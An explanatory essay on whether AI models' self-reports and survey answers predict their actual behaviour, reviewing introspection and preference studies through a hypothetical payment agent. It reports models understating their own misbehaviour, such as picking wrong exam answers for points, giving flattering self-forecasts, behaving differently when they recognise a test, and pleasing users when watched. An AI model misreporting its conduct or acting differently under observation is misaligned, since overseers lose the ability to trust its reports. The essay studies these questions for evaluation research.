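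The more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. On the exam test, models' forecasts for themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all the tests, asking about AI agents in general removed most of the average understatement, reducing the bias from −19 to −7 points, but it didn't bring individual forecasts closer to the truth, as the mean absolute error rose slightly from 25 to 27 points.

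Models may answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", but answer "How often do AI agents do this?" with an estimate. In the wording experiment with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero. Changing only the subject of the question reduced this to 49%.

Describing the misbehaviour more explicitly made the denials stronger. On the exam test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to zero when the prompt made clear that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%.

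Models might know how they behave but not admit it, so Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique designed for embarrassing questions. The model says only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, and the researcher compares the totals for lists with and without the sensitive one. The resulting forecasts had an average correlation of zero with behaviour across four tests. Asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time raised Llama 4 Maverick's correlation to 0.47 on the forbidden-tool test, but the same prompt failed with other models. Some models do seem to suppress their answers, but even when they stopped denying the behaviour, they rarely predicted it accurately.

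### Larger models and extra training

Blandfort and Pawar compared the frontier models with the smaller ones on four of the tests without tools. The correlation between the models' answers about themselves and their behaviour was 0.02 higher for the frontier models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. This is no evidence of improvement, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. Across all twelve entries, those with higher scores on knowledge questions also tended to give better forecasts of their own behaviour. The correlation was 0.48, which could easily be chance with so few entries, six of which are three models counted twice.

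With the items shown, frontier models did slightly better, at 0.36 compared with 0.32. However, answers to the generic question were just as accurate for them, and their answers about themselves fit the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. So any improvement seems to come from a better understanding of AI assistants in general.

Training a model on its own record is another possible remedy, but it can change the behaviour the model is supposed to predict. Suppose the payment agent makes refunds in 50 cases out of 100, and its developer trains it to give that number when asked. The training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that produce both its answers and its actions, so it might then make refunds in 65 cases. Its answer of 50 would describe an earlier version of the agent, and training it to answer 65 could change its behaviour again.

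Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on how often each had answered yes to groups of questions. They then tested whether each model could predict a tendency specific to itself, which was how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". All four got better at this, but their behaviour also changed. Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts after training matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.85. Blandfort and Pawar say this was also partly true of Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed most, but their published correlations show the opposite, with 0.74 for its old behaviour and 0.93 for its new behaviour. Training can therefore make a model's answers out of date, though it doesn't always do so.

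The improvement was also narrow. All four models became better at forecasting their own discrimination, even after allowing for some of them becoming more like other models. Their forecasts did not consistently improve on knowledge questions or on giving in to users.

These experiments provide less evidence about agents than about chatbots. Only four of the nine tests involved agents, and two of those scored the same recorded airline conversations. The correlations also leave out nine combinations of model and agent test in which the model never misbehaved. Those models might have recognised that they were being tested and behaved better than they would in real use. If so, a forecast of occasional misbehaviour would count as wrong even if it were accurate outside the test.

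### Self-reported habits

Safety tests may be a poor source of honest answers, because many of the questions ask a model to admit to misconduct. *AgentHabit* asked about mostly harmless habits, such as when an assistant asks the user questions or searches the web. It compared 14 models' answers with their behaviour on 86 everyday tasks. Each model did every task three times with a simulated user, and a judge model labelled the habits in each record without being told which model had produced it.

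A model's most common answer matched its most common behaviour for 50.9% of the 23 habits. Choosing at random would give 33.3%. The answers were therefore informative, but some were far off:

- In 91.4% of answers, models said that they typically ask the user questions both before and after giving a first full result. On average, they did so in 15.9% of tasks.
- In 96.4% of answers, they said that they explicitly admit their mistakes when a user points out a problem. They did so 22.9% of the time, and this was the most common behaviour of only one model.
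- In all the answers, they said that they explain when a user's requirements conflict and offer an alternative. They did so 42.8% of the time.

These percentages shouldn't match exactly, because the questionnaire asked for typical behaviour. A model that asks questions in both phases in 40% of tasks, and does each of the alternatives less often, would be right to choose that answer every time. But with four options, a model's most common behaviour must occur in at least 25% of tasks, so an average of 15.9% is too low for asking in both phases to have been every model's most common behaviour.

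Many of the wrong answers describe an ideal assistant, but others are unflattering. Models said in 67.9% of answers that they apply a user's requirements inconsistently, but they did so only 27.4% of the time. *AgentHabit* therefore cautions against concluding that models are generally biased towards desirable answers.

It also tested whether each model's answers described its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The answers matched the model's own most common behaviour for 50.9% of habits and other models' for 48.7%. A finer measure compared how often a model chose each answer with how often it showed each behaviour, where 1 means identical proportions. The answers scored 0.479 against the model's own behaviour and 0.476 against other models', a gap of 0.003. Because the models' behaviour had an average similarity of 0.80, a perfect self-report would have scored 1 for the model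 itself and about 0.80 for the others, a gap of about 0.20.

Random answers scored higher on this measure, at 0.581, even though they matched fewer of the most common behaviours. Random answers are spread over all the options, so they overlap somewhat with almost any pattern of behaviour. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its answers may hardly overlap with its behaviour.

The averages hide differences between models. Claude Opus 5's answers matched its own habits 56.5% of the time and other models' habits only 31.8%. On both measures, the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 described themselves better than they described others, while most of the rest did not. Stronger models might know themselves better, but the same pattern could appear if every model described the same ideal assistant, because the models that behaved most like that ideal would seem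 to know themselves. Most GPT and Claude models did explain conflicting requirements and offer alternatives, as every model claimed to. To rule out this second explanation, one would have to check whether other models' answers describe Claude Opus 5's habits as well as its own answers do.

### The case for privileged access

Some researchers think models can report things about themselves that an outsider could not work out from the same evidence. This is called privileged access, a term from philosophy. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which you can notice in yourself without watching your behavior, while other people have to infer it. A model can also have self-knowledge without privileged access, for example by learning facts about itself from its training data.

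In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for privileged access. They asked models to predict a property of their own reply to a prompt, such as whether it would be an even number or favour the option that brings in more money. Before training, models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on tens of thousands of examples of its own behaviour raised its average accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

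After Llama 70B and GPT-4o were trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, Llama predicted its own replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, even though GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a trained model's behaviour without telling it about the change, and its predictions followed the new behaviour. It could hardly have done this by memorising a description of its old behaviour. However, the method failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

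This is consistent with Blandfort and Pawar's main result, because the two studies measured different things. Binder and colleagues asked about one reply to one prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something across many situations, without training the models first. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training with 30,000 examples, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general forecasts and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

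As a possible explanation, Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model can work out internally how it would reply to a prompt and then report a property of that reply. This method wouldn't work for the rate at which the model acts across hundreds of situations, because no single reply contains that rate. If they are right, the payment agent might be able to say whether it would refund the overpayment in front of it but not how many refunds it makes in a month.

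Other experiments show that models can sometimes describe a general tendency of their own. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cites a study from the same year in which Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and others trained models to write insecure code. The models then described themselves with statements such as "The code I write is insecure." Most assistants don't write insecure code on purpose, so general knowledge of assistants is a poor explanation for that answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites another experiment, in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when classifying things. The models reported those weights accurately.

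These results conflict with the idea that everything models say about themselves is generic. But they don't show that models can describe preferences nobody deliberately trained into them, which is what most surveys ask about. The knowledge might also have come from the training examples. Another model that saw the insecure code could say that the code's author writes insecure code, so these self-descriptions may not be introspection by Binder and colleagues' definition. Whether they are introspection matters less to someone running a survey, who mainly needs the answer to be right about this model.

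### Where the introspection studies disagree

Researchers disagree about whether privileged access explains Binder and colleagues' result. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and others found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce. The paper takes a middle position, that models do predict themselves better because the predicting and predicted models have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't require any awareness of how they process information.

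*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same kind of comparison and found no privileged access. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how they would respond if something about the prompt changed. Both improved, but in each case the other model did equally well after training on the same facts. This conflicts with the claim that such training generally gives a model special access to itself. It may be compatible with Binder and colleagues' result, since these models were much smaller and had to predict the effect of a change.

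Two studies that used other methods found an advantage for self-prediction. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models without special training predicted the distribution of their own answers more accurately than other models did (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when the other models were stronger.

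A similar comparison in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had the opposite result. Models wrote factual or crazy sentences and then judged their own temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A model that has just written a crazy sentence can guess that its temperature is high, but so can anyone who reads the sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models judged their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures. This doesn't refute the studies of answers and explanations, because a model could predict its replies well without being able to detect a setting.

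Blandfort and Pawar's data suggest how a model could have an advantage on particular items without having a picture of itself. In the development situations, they showed models knowledge questions and asked how another named model would do on them. The forecasts correlated at 0.28 with the forecasting model's own performance and at only 0.21 with the named model's. Reading a question may prompt a model to try to answer it, and that attempt may then influence its forecast for any model. Models' forecasts for themselves also showed an advantage on these questions, but it nearly vanished in the held-out situations, so this explanation is tentative.

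Some introspection studies test whether models can detect their current internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* reports that Claude models sometimes detected when researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept. Singh and colleagues argue that the models may only have noticed that something was unusual. They tested four other models and added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal state. The models often reported tampering in that condition too. Even if models can reliably detect tampering, noticing a change in their current state is a different ability from knowing how often they give refunds.

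## What a gap would show about the survey

The payment agent forecasts that it will refund an unnoticed overpayment in 90 cases out of 100, and then refunds 40. If the company only wants to predict refunds, it already knows enough, because the forecast was 50 points too high whatever the reason. The reason matters if the company wants to repair the survey, change the agent or find out what the agent prefers. It is tempting to conclude that the agent misreported its preference, but that conclusion needs four premises:

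1. The question and the task concerned the same preference.
2. Both measurements were reliable.
3. The agent had that preference both when it answered and when it acted.
4. Nothing else determined the action.

### Testing the premises

The obvious objection to the first premise is that the survey question and the act were about different things. Researchers can answer this by matching the question to the act, and in the experiments described earlier, doing so closed only a modest part of the gap. A harder objection is that the "action" may be only another answer, as with Gu and colleagues' vignette choices. A gap between two answers can't show which one is wrong. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, by contrast, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start the one they chose. It is debatable whether this matters to a model, but the choice at least has a consequence that a survey answer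 lacks.

The second premise often fails because the task is unreliable, as Frey and colleagues found with people. Running the task more often is the usual remedy, but it doesn't remove some errors. If an agent would otherwise refund 95% of the time but chooses at random in a fifth of cases, it will refund 86% of the time (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50), however many runs the researcher adds. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* shows a similar effect in models of human choice, where noise can make people who are on average neutral about risk look as if they seek or avoid it.

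Scoring errors don't average out either. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) had models play simulated poker and compared the move each model announced with the move it made. When a program picked out the announced move from phrases in the model's reasoning, the two differed 26.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models had to announce the move on a labelled line, the figures were 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked up moves that the model mentioned only in passing. Playing more hands would have reduced the margin of error without correcting this mistake.

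The third premise is doubtful because the question and the task are different prompts, and a model might form a different preference in response to each. A researcher can partly check this by repeating both measurements in several contexts. If the payment agent keeps forecasting about 90 refunds and making about 40, its preference isn't changing from one context to the next. But repetition alone can't rule out that the preference depends on whether the agent is answering or acting.

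Taken literally, the fourth premise is false for almost any action. To make a refund, the agent has to notice the overpayment, use the payment tool correctly and have permission to send money. The question "How much do you care about returning people's money?" is only about the preference, so any of these other factors could explain a gap between the answer and the action. A forecast of what the agent will do is supposed to take all of them into account. If the survey showed the agent the same ledger and instructions as the task, an agent whose instructions forbid refunds should have forecast few refunds. It is therefore easier to show that a forecast was wrong than that a stated preference was.

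### The survey may misreport

People's answers often look better than their conduct. *Nudging to donate organs* cites a study in which most consumers said they would stop buying a brand if its maker used child labour, but significantly fewer did so. Models also tend to make more flattering forecasts for themselves than for AI agents in general.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can describe the trade-offs behind their decisions. The models read descriptions of patients and diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In separate prompts, they estimated the probability that each patient was ill and stated how much weight they gave to avoiding a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral. Yamin and colleagues also inferred the weights that best explained each model's decisions, given its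 probability estimates. The table shows how often the stated weights and the inferred weights each implied the decision that the model made.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. A fairer test would use decisions left out of the fitting. Even so, the stated costs did badly. Random guessing among the three options would match a third of decisions, and the costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer. All the models also tended to rate a missed diagnosis as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

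This is good evidence that the models described their own trade-offs poorly. But it covers only their choices in vignettes, since no real patient received a diagnosis.

### The task may mislead

Economists have long known that actions can be a poor guide to preferences. For example, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, discuss estimating how much people value their lives from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. The estimate assumes that workers can judge small risks of death, which people do badly, and that the jobs don't differ in other ways. People who believe life is priceless can also forget to wear a seatbelt. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour isn't automatically better than asking.

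Questionnaires also predicted related outcomes better than a behavioural task did among students at low-income French schools, according to *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*. Teachers' ratings predicted these outcomes best, although researchers had expected the ratings to be the worst measure.

An action is especially hard to interpret without knowing what the agent believed. In the medical experiment, let p be the probability that a patient is ill, and leave deferral aside. Diagnosing an illness has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and ruling it out has an expected cost of p × the cost of a missed diagnosis. A model that minimises expected cost should therefore diagnose an illness when

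cost of a missed diagnosis / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p) / p

If a model diagnoses an illness that it thinks is 30% likely, it must consider a missed diagnosis more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the illness is 60% likely, the ratio only has to exceed 0.67, so the model could consider the false alarm worse. Similarly, a payment agent that keeps an overpayment might not care about the member, or might believe the money is a deposit for next month.

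Yamin and colleagues had to ask the models for these beliefs, so their behavioural measure partly relies on a survey. To check how much this mattered, they added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the typical cost ratios changed by no more than 2.5%. But the ratios changed substantially when they put a probability into the decision prompt. Models that had deferred almost every time in some settings became more decisive. Near-constant deferral could mean that a model treats a wrong diagnosis as very bad, or that it was trained not to diagnose people, and we can't tell which from the decisions alone.

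Saying that a task distorts an agent's true preference assumes that the agent has one. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, economists once assumed that people's preferences are complete, consistent and independent of irrelevant features of the situation, but behavioural research has found systematic exceptions. *Be Happy* describes a resulting objection to policies that aim to give people what they "really" want: if biases are so common, it is hard to identify the true preferences people would have without them.

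### The agent may have no single preference

Some psychologists and economists think people often construct a preference when they have to choose, instead of looking up one they already have. Experiments by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, described in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, support this idea. People chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. For example, someone might choose a likely win of $10 over a long shot at $60, then set a higher price on the long shot. The way a question is asked seems to affect how people judge the options. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* notes that researchers still debate whether preferences are fixed or constructed.

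According to *Preferences as fairness judgments*, people may not have a complete ranking ready for a survey to measure, because working one out would take enormous mental effort. A person who has never compared two medical treatments may not prefer either until a researcher asks.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose a related idea about models. A model may have several rankings, each consistent in itself, and draw on different ones at different times. For example, the payment agent might use each of these rankings a third of the time:

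- refund the money, ask the user, close the account
- ask the user, close the account, refund the money
- close the account, refund the money, ask the user

Across many choices between two options, the agent would choose refunding over asking, asking over closing, and closing over refunding, each two thirds of the time. These preferences would form a cycle even though none of its rankings contains one.

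Chawla and colleagues repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between two items. The models chose which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, the order and the labels of the options.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, a single noisy ranking of the kind they tested implies that it prefers A to C at least 70% of the time. If it preferred A to C only 40% of the time, the shortfall would be 30 points. They compared such shortfalls with those expected from sampling noise, and rejected the single ranking for nearly every combination of model and task. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male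 executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. The probability of choosing item i over item j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

where πₖ is how often the model uses ranking k, αₖ is how often it picks at random while using it, θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ranking, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The mixture predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings, which counts rarely used ones for less, was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 1.9 for Gemma 3 12B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Gemma 4 31B still had about three rankings for jokes.

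These rankings may not represent competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also appeared to have three rankings of cities by population. Two of them ranked Denver third in the sample, and the most common one ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and treat the rankings in the moral task as different value systems, but they had no independent evidence of what the rankings represent. In simulations, their method became less accurate with five rankings, which makes the estimate of 4.9 for DeepSeek less reliable.

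A mixture of rankings doesn't necessarily produce a gap between survey answers and actions. Suppose the payment agent uses a ranking that favours refunds 60% of the time, both when it answers "Would you refund this?" and when it acts. It will say yes and make refunds at the same average rate, although a single answer will contradict a single action in 48% of cases. The averages differ only if the agent uses the rankings in different proportions when it is asked and when it has to act. Chawla and colleagues didn't compare surveys with actions, so they didn't test this.

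Stronger models may have more settled preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that more capable models less often chose task A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 12 on a capability index, to GPT-5.4, which scored 57, whereas the largest model Chawla and colleagues tested had 35 billion parameters. The lack of a single preference is therefore a less likely explanation for gaps in frontier models, at least for choices between tasks. But a model that chooses consistently between tasks can still rank them differently in a survey.

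### The agent may not apply the preference it states

An agent might report its preference correctly and then fail to act on it, just as a person who wants to save money might misread a price. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) looked for failures of this kind in advice. Its framework, VALDI, has 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance. For each one, a model indicated whether it would encourage, discourage or stay neutral about ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then wrote a reply, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning, and another model identified the values in the reply.

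The table shows how well the replies matched the stated values in 500 of the situations. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, and random labels would score about 0.3.

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made the match worse for every model except Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. It kept security and universalism (concern for people in general) more often. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later training may favour replies that sound socially acceptable, though they didn't test this.

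These scores probably overstate the failure. A reply that leaves out a value counts as neutral about it, so a model that would encourage five values but writes a short reply about only two scores poorly without contradicting itself. Dropping a value between the reasoning and the reply can also be sensible. A model might consider whether a new job would give the user more power, then decide that power isn't her concern.

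Rakshit and colleagues also built a system that compared GPT-4o's replies with its stated values and rewrote the replies. This raised the score from 0.451 to 0.577, while correcting only the reasoning left it at 0.444. The same method guided the rewriting and scored it, but in blind comparisons people also preferred the rewritten replies about two thirds of the time, excluding ties. The result fits the idea that the model fails to apply its values, but it is weak evidence that the values were the model's own, because the system might have worked just as well with a list of someone else's values.

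Wang's poker study shows more precisely where such a failure can occur. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) had reported a "knowing-doing gap" between models' reasoning and their moves, using another model to score how consistent the two were. Wang split this gap into two possible mismatches, one between the reasoning and the announced decision and one between the decision and the move. When models announced the decision on a labelled line, the move almost always matched it.

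To test the first step, Wang had each model estimate its chance of winning the hand and its pot odds, which are the share of the final pot it would have to pay to stay in. Each model also restated a rule from the prompt: fold if the chance is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a chance of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The chance was more than 0.05 above the pot odds, so the rule required a raise, but the model called because its hand had only "marginal strength".

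About a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could interpret were of this kind, compared with 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Haiku's other interpretable errors came from bad estimates or were close calls. When Haiku broke the rule, it was too cautious 99.5% of the time. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of its decisions.

Poor arithmetic doesn't easily explain why Haiku erred only toward caution, since it should sometimes make a model too bold. Haiku may instead have had a preference for caution that competed with the rule. Haiku restated the rule, but the rule came from the prompt, so this didn't show that Haiku preferred to play that way. If the rule had been Haiku's own survey answer, it could equally be that the answer was wrong and the cautious play revealed the real preference. When a reminder closes the gap, the better explanation is that the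 model failed to apply its preference, and the reminder here closed about half of it.

The 0.7% figure is also weak evidence about surveys, because the model announced its move a line or so before making it and could copy the announcement. If the survey had been given in a separate conversation, the model would have no answer to copy.

### Blocked actions and recognised tests

Instructions can stop an agent from doing what it says it prefers. If the payment agent's system prompt tells it to make only the payments users request, it may leave an overpayment alone even if it strongly favours refunds. A researcher can test for this by deleting that line and running the task again.

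A researcher can't delete refusal training, because its effects are in the model's weights. The training can block actions, as when models refused to pay a charity linked to Hamas in Betley and colleagues' experiment. It can also block answers, which may be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on most of Gu and colleagues' general questions. If a preference is just a regular tendency to pick one option over another, a trained refusal is a preference too. The idea that the training hides the model's real preference is useful only if it predicts something, such as how the model will behave when harmless rewording no longer triggers the refusal.

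Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, report that more capable models recognise tests more often. The effect on the gap depends on which measurement the model recognises. Suppose the payment agent makes 40 refunds per 100 overpayments in ordinary use:

- If it recognises only the survey, it might forecast 90 and refund 40. The survey is at fault.
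- If it recognises only the task, it might forecast 40 and refund 90. The survey looks wrong but describes ordinary use correctly.
- If it recognises both, it might forecast 90 and refund 90. There is no gap, and both figures are wrong.

An agent doesn't have to realise it is being tested for this to happen. If a ledger has three entries and one is an obvious overpayment, showing it to the agent is almost the same as asking about a refund. A researcher can disguise the task by hiding the overpayment among 40 ordinary entries, but this also makes the overpayment harder to find. If the agent then makes fewer refunds, it may have behaved worse because it no longer recognised the test, or it may have missed the overpayment. Asking a fresh copy of the agent to look for overpayments in the same ledger helps to separate these explanations.

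### Changes that help to tell the explanations apart

The table lists six changes to the experiment and the result each explanation predicts. The predictions are tendencies, since more than one explanation can be true at once.

| Change | The survey misreports | The task misleads | There is no single preference | The agent fails to apply its preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the question to the act | Gap remains | Gap remains unless the question also describes what limits the action | Answers move towards actions, because both prompts now contain similar cues | Gap remains |
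| Add a neutral option | Few neutral answers | Few neutral answers | Many neutral answers | Few neutral answers |
| Ask about AI agents in general | If the answer was flattering, the new one is closer to the agent's actions | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Remove the constraint on the action | Actions stay the same | Actions move towards the answer | Actions may move either way | Actions stay the same, but a reminder to apply the preference changes them |
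| Repeat in a new context | Same gap | Same gap if the constraint remains | Answers, actions or both change | Same gap, or errors in the same direction |
| Disguise the test | Disguising the survey makes the answer less flattering | Disguising the task changes the actions | Either may change | Little change |

As an invented example, suppose each version of the payment agent runs 100 times. The first version is forecast to issue 90 refunds but issues 40.

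The researcher rewrites the question to specify the amount, the member and the payment tool. The forecast falls only to 85, so a vague question wasn't the main problem. When she asks the agent whether it would make the refund and allows "it depends", it gives that answer six times. It forecasts 70 refunds for AI agents in general, which suggests that its forecast for itself may be somewhat flattering. She then replaces the shared house in the ledger with a sports club, and the agent forecasts 86 refunds and makes 42, so a preference that changes with the setting looks unlikely.

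Next she finds an instruction in the task's system prompt to make only the payments that users request. When she removes it, refunds rise from 40 to 75, far more than chance would explain, so the instruction accounts for most of the gap. She then restores it and adds it to the survey question, and the forecast drops from 85 to 45. The agent could predict its behaviour under the instruction, but the original question hadn't mentioned it. If the forecast had stayed at 85, she would have had good reason to say that the survey was inaccurate.

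When neither prompt contains the rule, then, the agent forecasts 85 refunds and makes 75. She hides the overpayment among 40 other entries, and refunds fall to 65. A fresh copy of the agent, asked to look for overpayments, finds 80 out of 100. If the working agent also noticed 80, it refunded about 81% of them, which is close to its forecast. It probably noticed fewer, since nobody told it to look. Missed errors could therefore explain much of the remaining difference, and she has little evidence that the agent misreports how willing it is to make refunds.

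She would have concluded differently if deleting the rule had changed nothing and the agent had often written in its notes that the member should get her money back. Those notes would have been evidence that the agent had failed to apply its preference, especially if reminding it to act on them had led to more refunds.

### Why agreement doesn't prove that the survey is right

A survey and a task can agree because the same bias affects both. Several models in *AI Revealed Preferences* strongly tended to choose an option because of its position. If a researcher always lists the refund first in both the survey and the task, a model that favours first options will choose the refund both times. If the researcher swapped the order in both, the model would appear to dislike refunds just as consistently. Swapping the order in only one would expose the bias, because the model's survey answer would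 no longer match its action.

A tendency to please people is harder to remove. *AI Revealed Preferences* also found that models avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, which means a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. The models showed this tendency in their choice of work, so measuring actions instead of survey answers doesn't necessarily remove it. An agent with this tendency could promise a refund in a survey and send one when the user seems to be watching, but behave differently when nobody has noticed the error.

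Both prompts may make the approved answer obvious, as questionnaires and vignettes can. Agreement is therefore more convincing when the two measurements are likely to go wrong in different ways. If the agent's forecasts also matched the company's records of overpayments that no user had mentioned, it would be much less likely that the agent was just giving the approved answer.

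## When a survey can replace behavioural measurement

Whether the company can survey its payment agent instead of testing it depends on how the company will use the result. If every forecast is 40 points too low, the company can't use the forecasts to set a refund budget, but it can still use them to choose which accounts a person should check. The table lists five uses, how the survey answers must match the agent's behaviour for each, and which errors do little harm.

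| Use | What has to agree | Errors that do little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a rate | The average forecast and the average rate of action | Errors that cancel out across situations |
| Ranking situations | The order of the situations | A similar error in every situation |
| Comparing models | The order of the models on the same situations | A bias that all the models share |
| Detecting the effect of a change | The change in forecasts and the change in actions | A bias that is the same before and after |
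| Choosing what to test next | High forecasts and a higher than average chance of a problem | Most errors, because the tests will reveal them |

Survey answers can rank models in the wrong order if one model understates its behaviour more than another. Suppose a buyer wants the agent that makes the fewest unauthorised payments. Agent A forecasts three per 100 accounts and makes five, while agent B forecasts one and makes 12. A buyer who relied on the forecasts would choose agent B, even though it makes more unauthorised payments.

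A survey can be least accurate and still be useful when it is used only to choose what to test next. Suppose 20 of 200 situations lead the agent to make a serious mistake, and the company can test only 40. If it picks them at random, it will find about four of the 20. If it picks the 40 where the survey predicts a mistake is most likely and finds eight, the survey has doubled the number of problems found. But the other 160 situations still include 12 problems, so the company can't conclude that the situations it didn't test are safe.

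### Treatment effects and surrogate endpoints

It is harder to use a survey to find out whether a new instruction has changed an agent's behaviour. Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as survival. A surrogate gives quicker results, but a treatment can improve it without improving the outcome. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs for irregular heartbeats in people who had had a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats were a sign of a higher risk of death, and the drugs suppressed them. But patients who took either of two of the drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

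A survey answer stands in for an action. The payment agent's forecasts may rise after a developer adds "return any money that isn't ours" to the system prompt simply because the agent is repeating the instruction, even if its forecasts rank situations correctly. To rely on the survey, the developer would need a record of how earlier prompt changes affected both forecasts and refunds. If the changes that moved forecasts most had also moved refunds most, the survey would be a reasonable guide to the effect of the next prompt change. It would be a worse guide to the effect of retraining the model, which is a different kind of change.

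Simulations of people show how badly a surrogate can fail here. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment that tested 11 ways to change climate beliefs and behaviour. They measured how far the simulated responses and effects were from the real ones.

On individual responses, the models were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, nearly matching simple regressions fitted to human data, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the effects were off by about nine points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the error on individual responses and the error on effects correlated at only 0.10.

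Choosing a prompt because it produces realistic responses could make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of similar respondents, individual responses became more accurate for all three models, but the error in the estimated effects grew in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about behaviour, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A researcher therefore can't infer accurate effects from accurate responses. Li and Ji were simulating people, though, so their results don't show whether an agent's answers track changes in its own actions.

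### How economists validated a survey against behaviour

Economists have built a questionnaire that replaces behavioural tasks for some purposes, by selecting questions that predict behaviour. *The Preference Survey Module* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) covers risk-taking, patience, trust, altruism, and two kinds of reciprocity (rewarding kindness and punishing unfairness). The researchers had 409 students in Bonn answer 199 candidate questions and complete tasks with real payoffs. The students earned an average of €64, including a fixed fee.

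The students answered questions about each preference in one session and did the task that measured it in another, a week apart. About half the students did the two sessions in the opposite order. For every preference except altruism, Falk and colleagues averaged two measures of behaviour to reduce noise.

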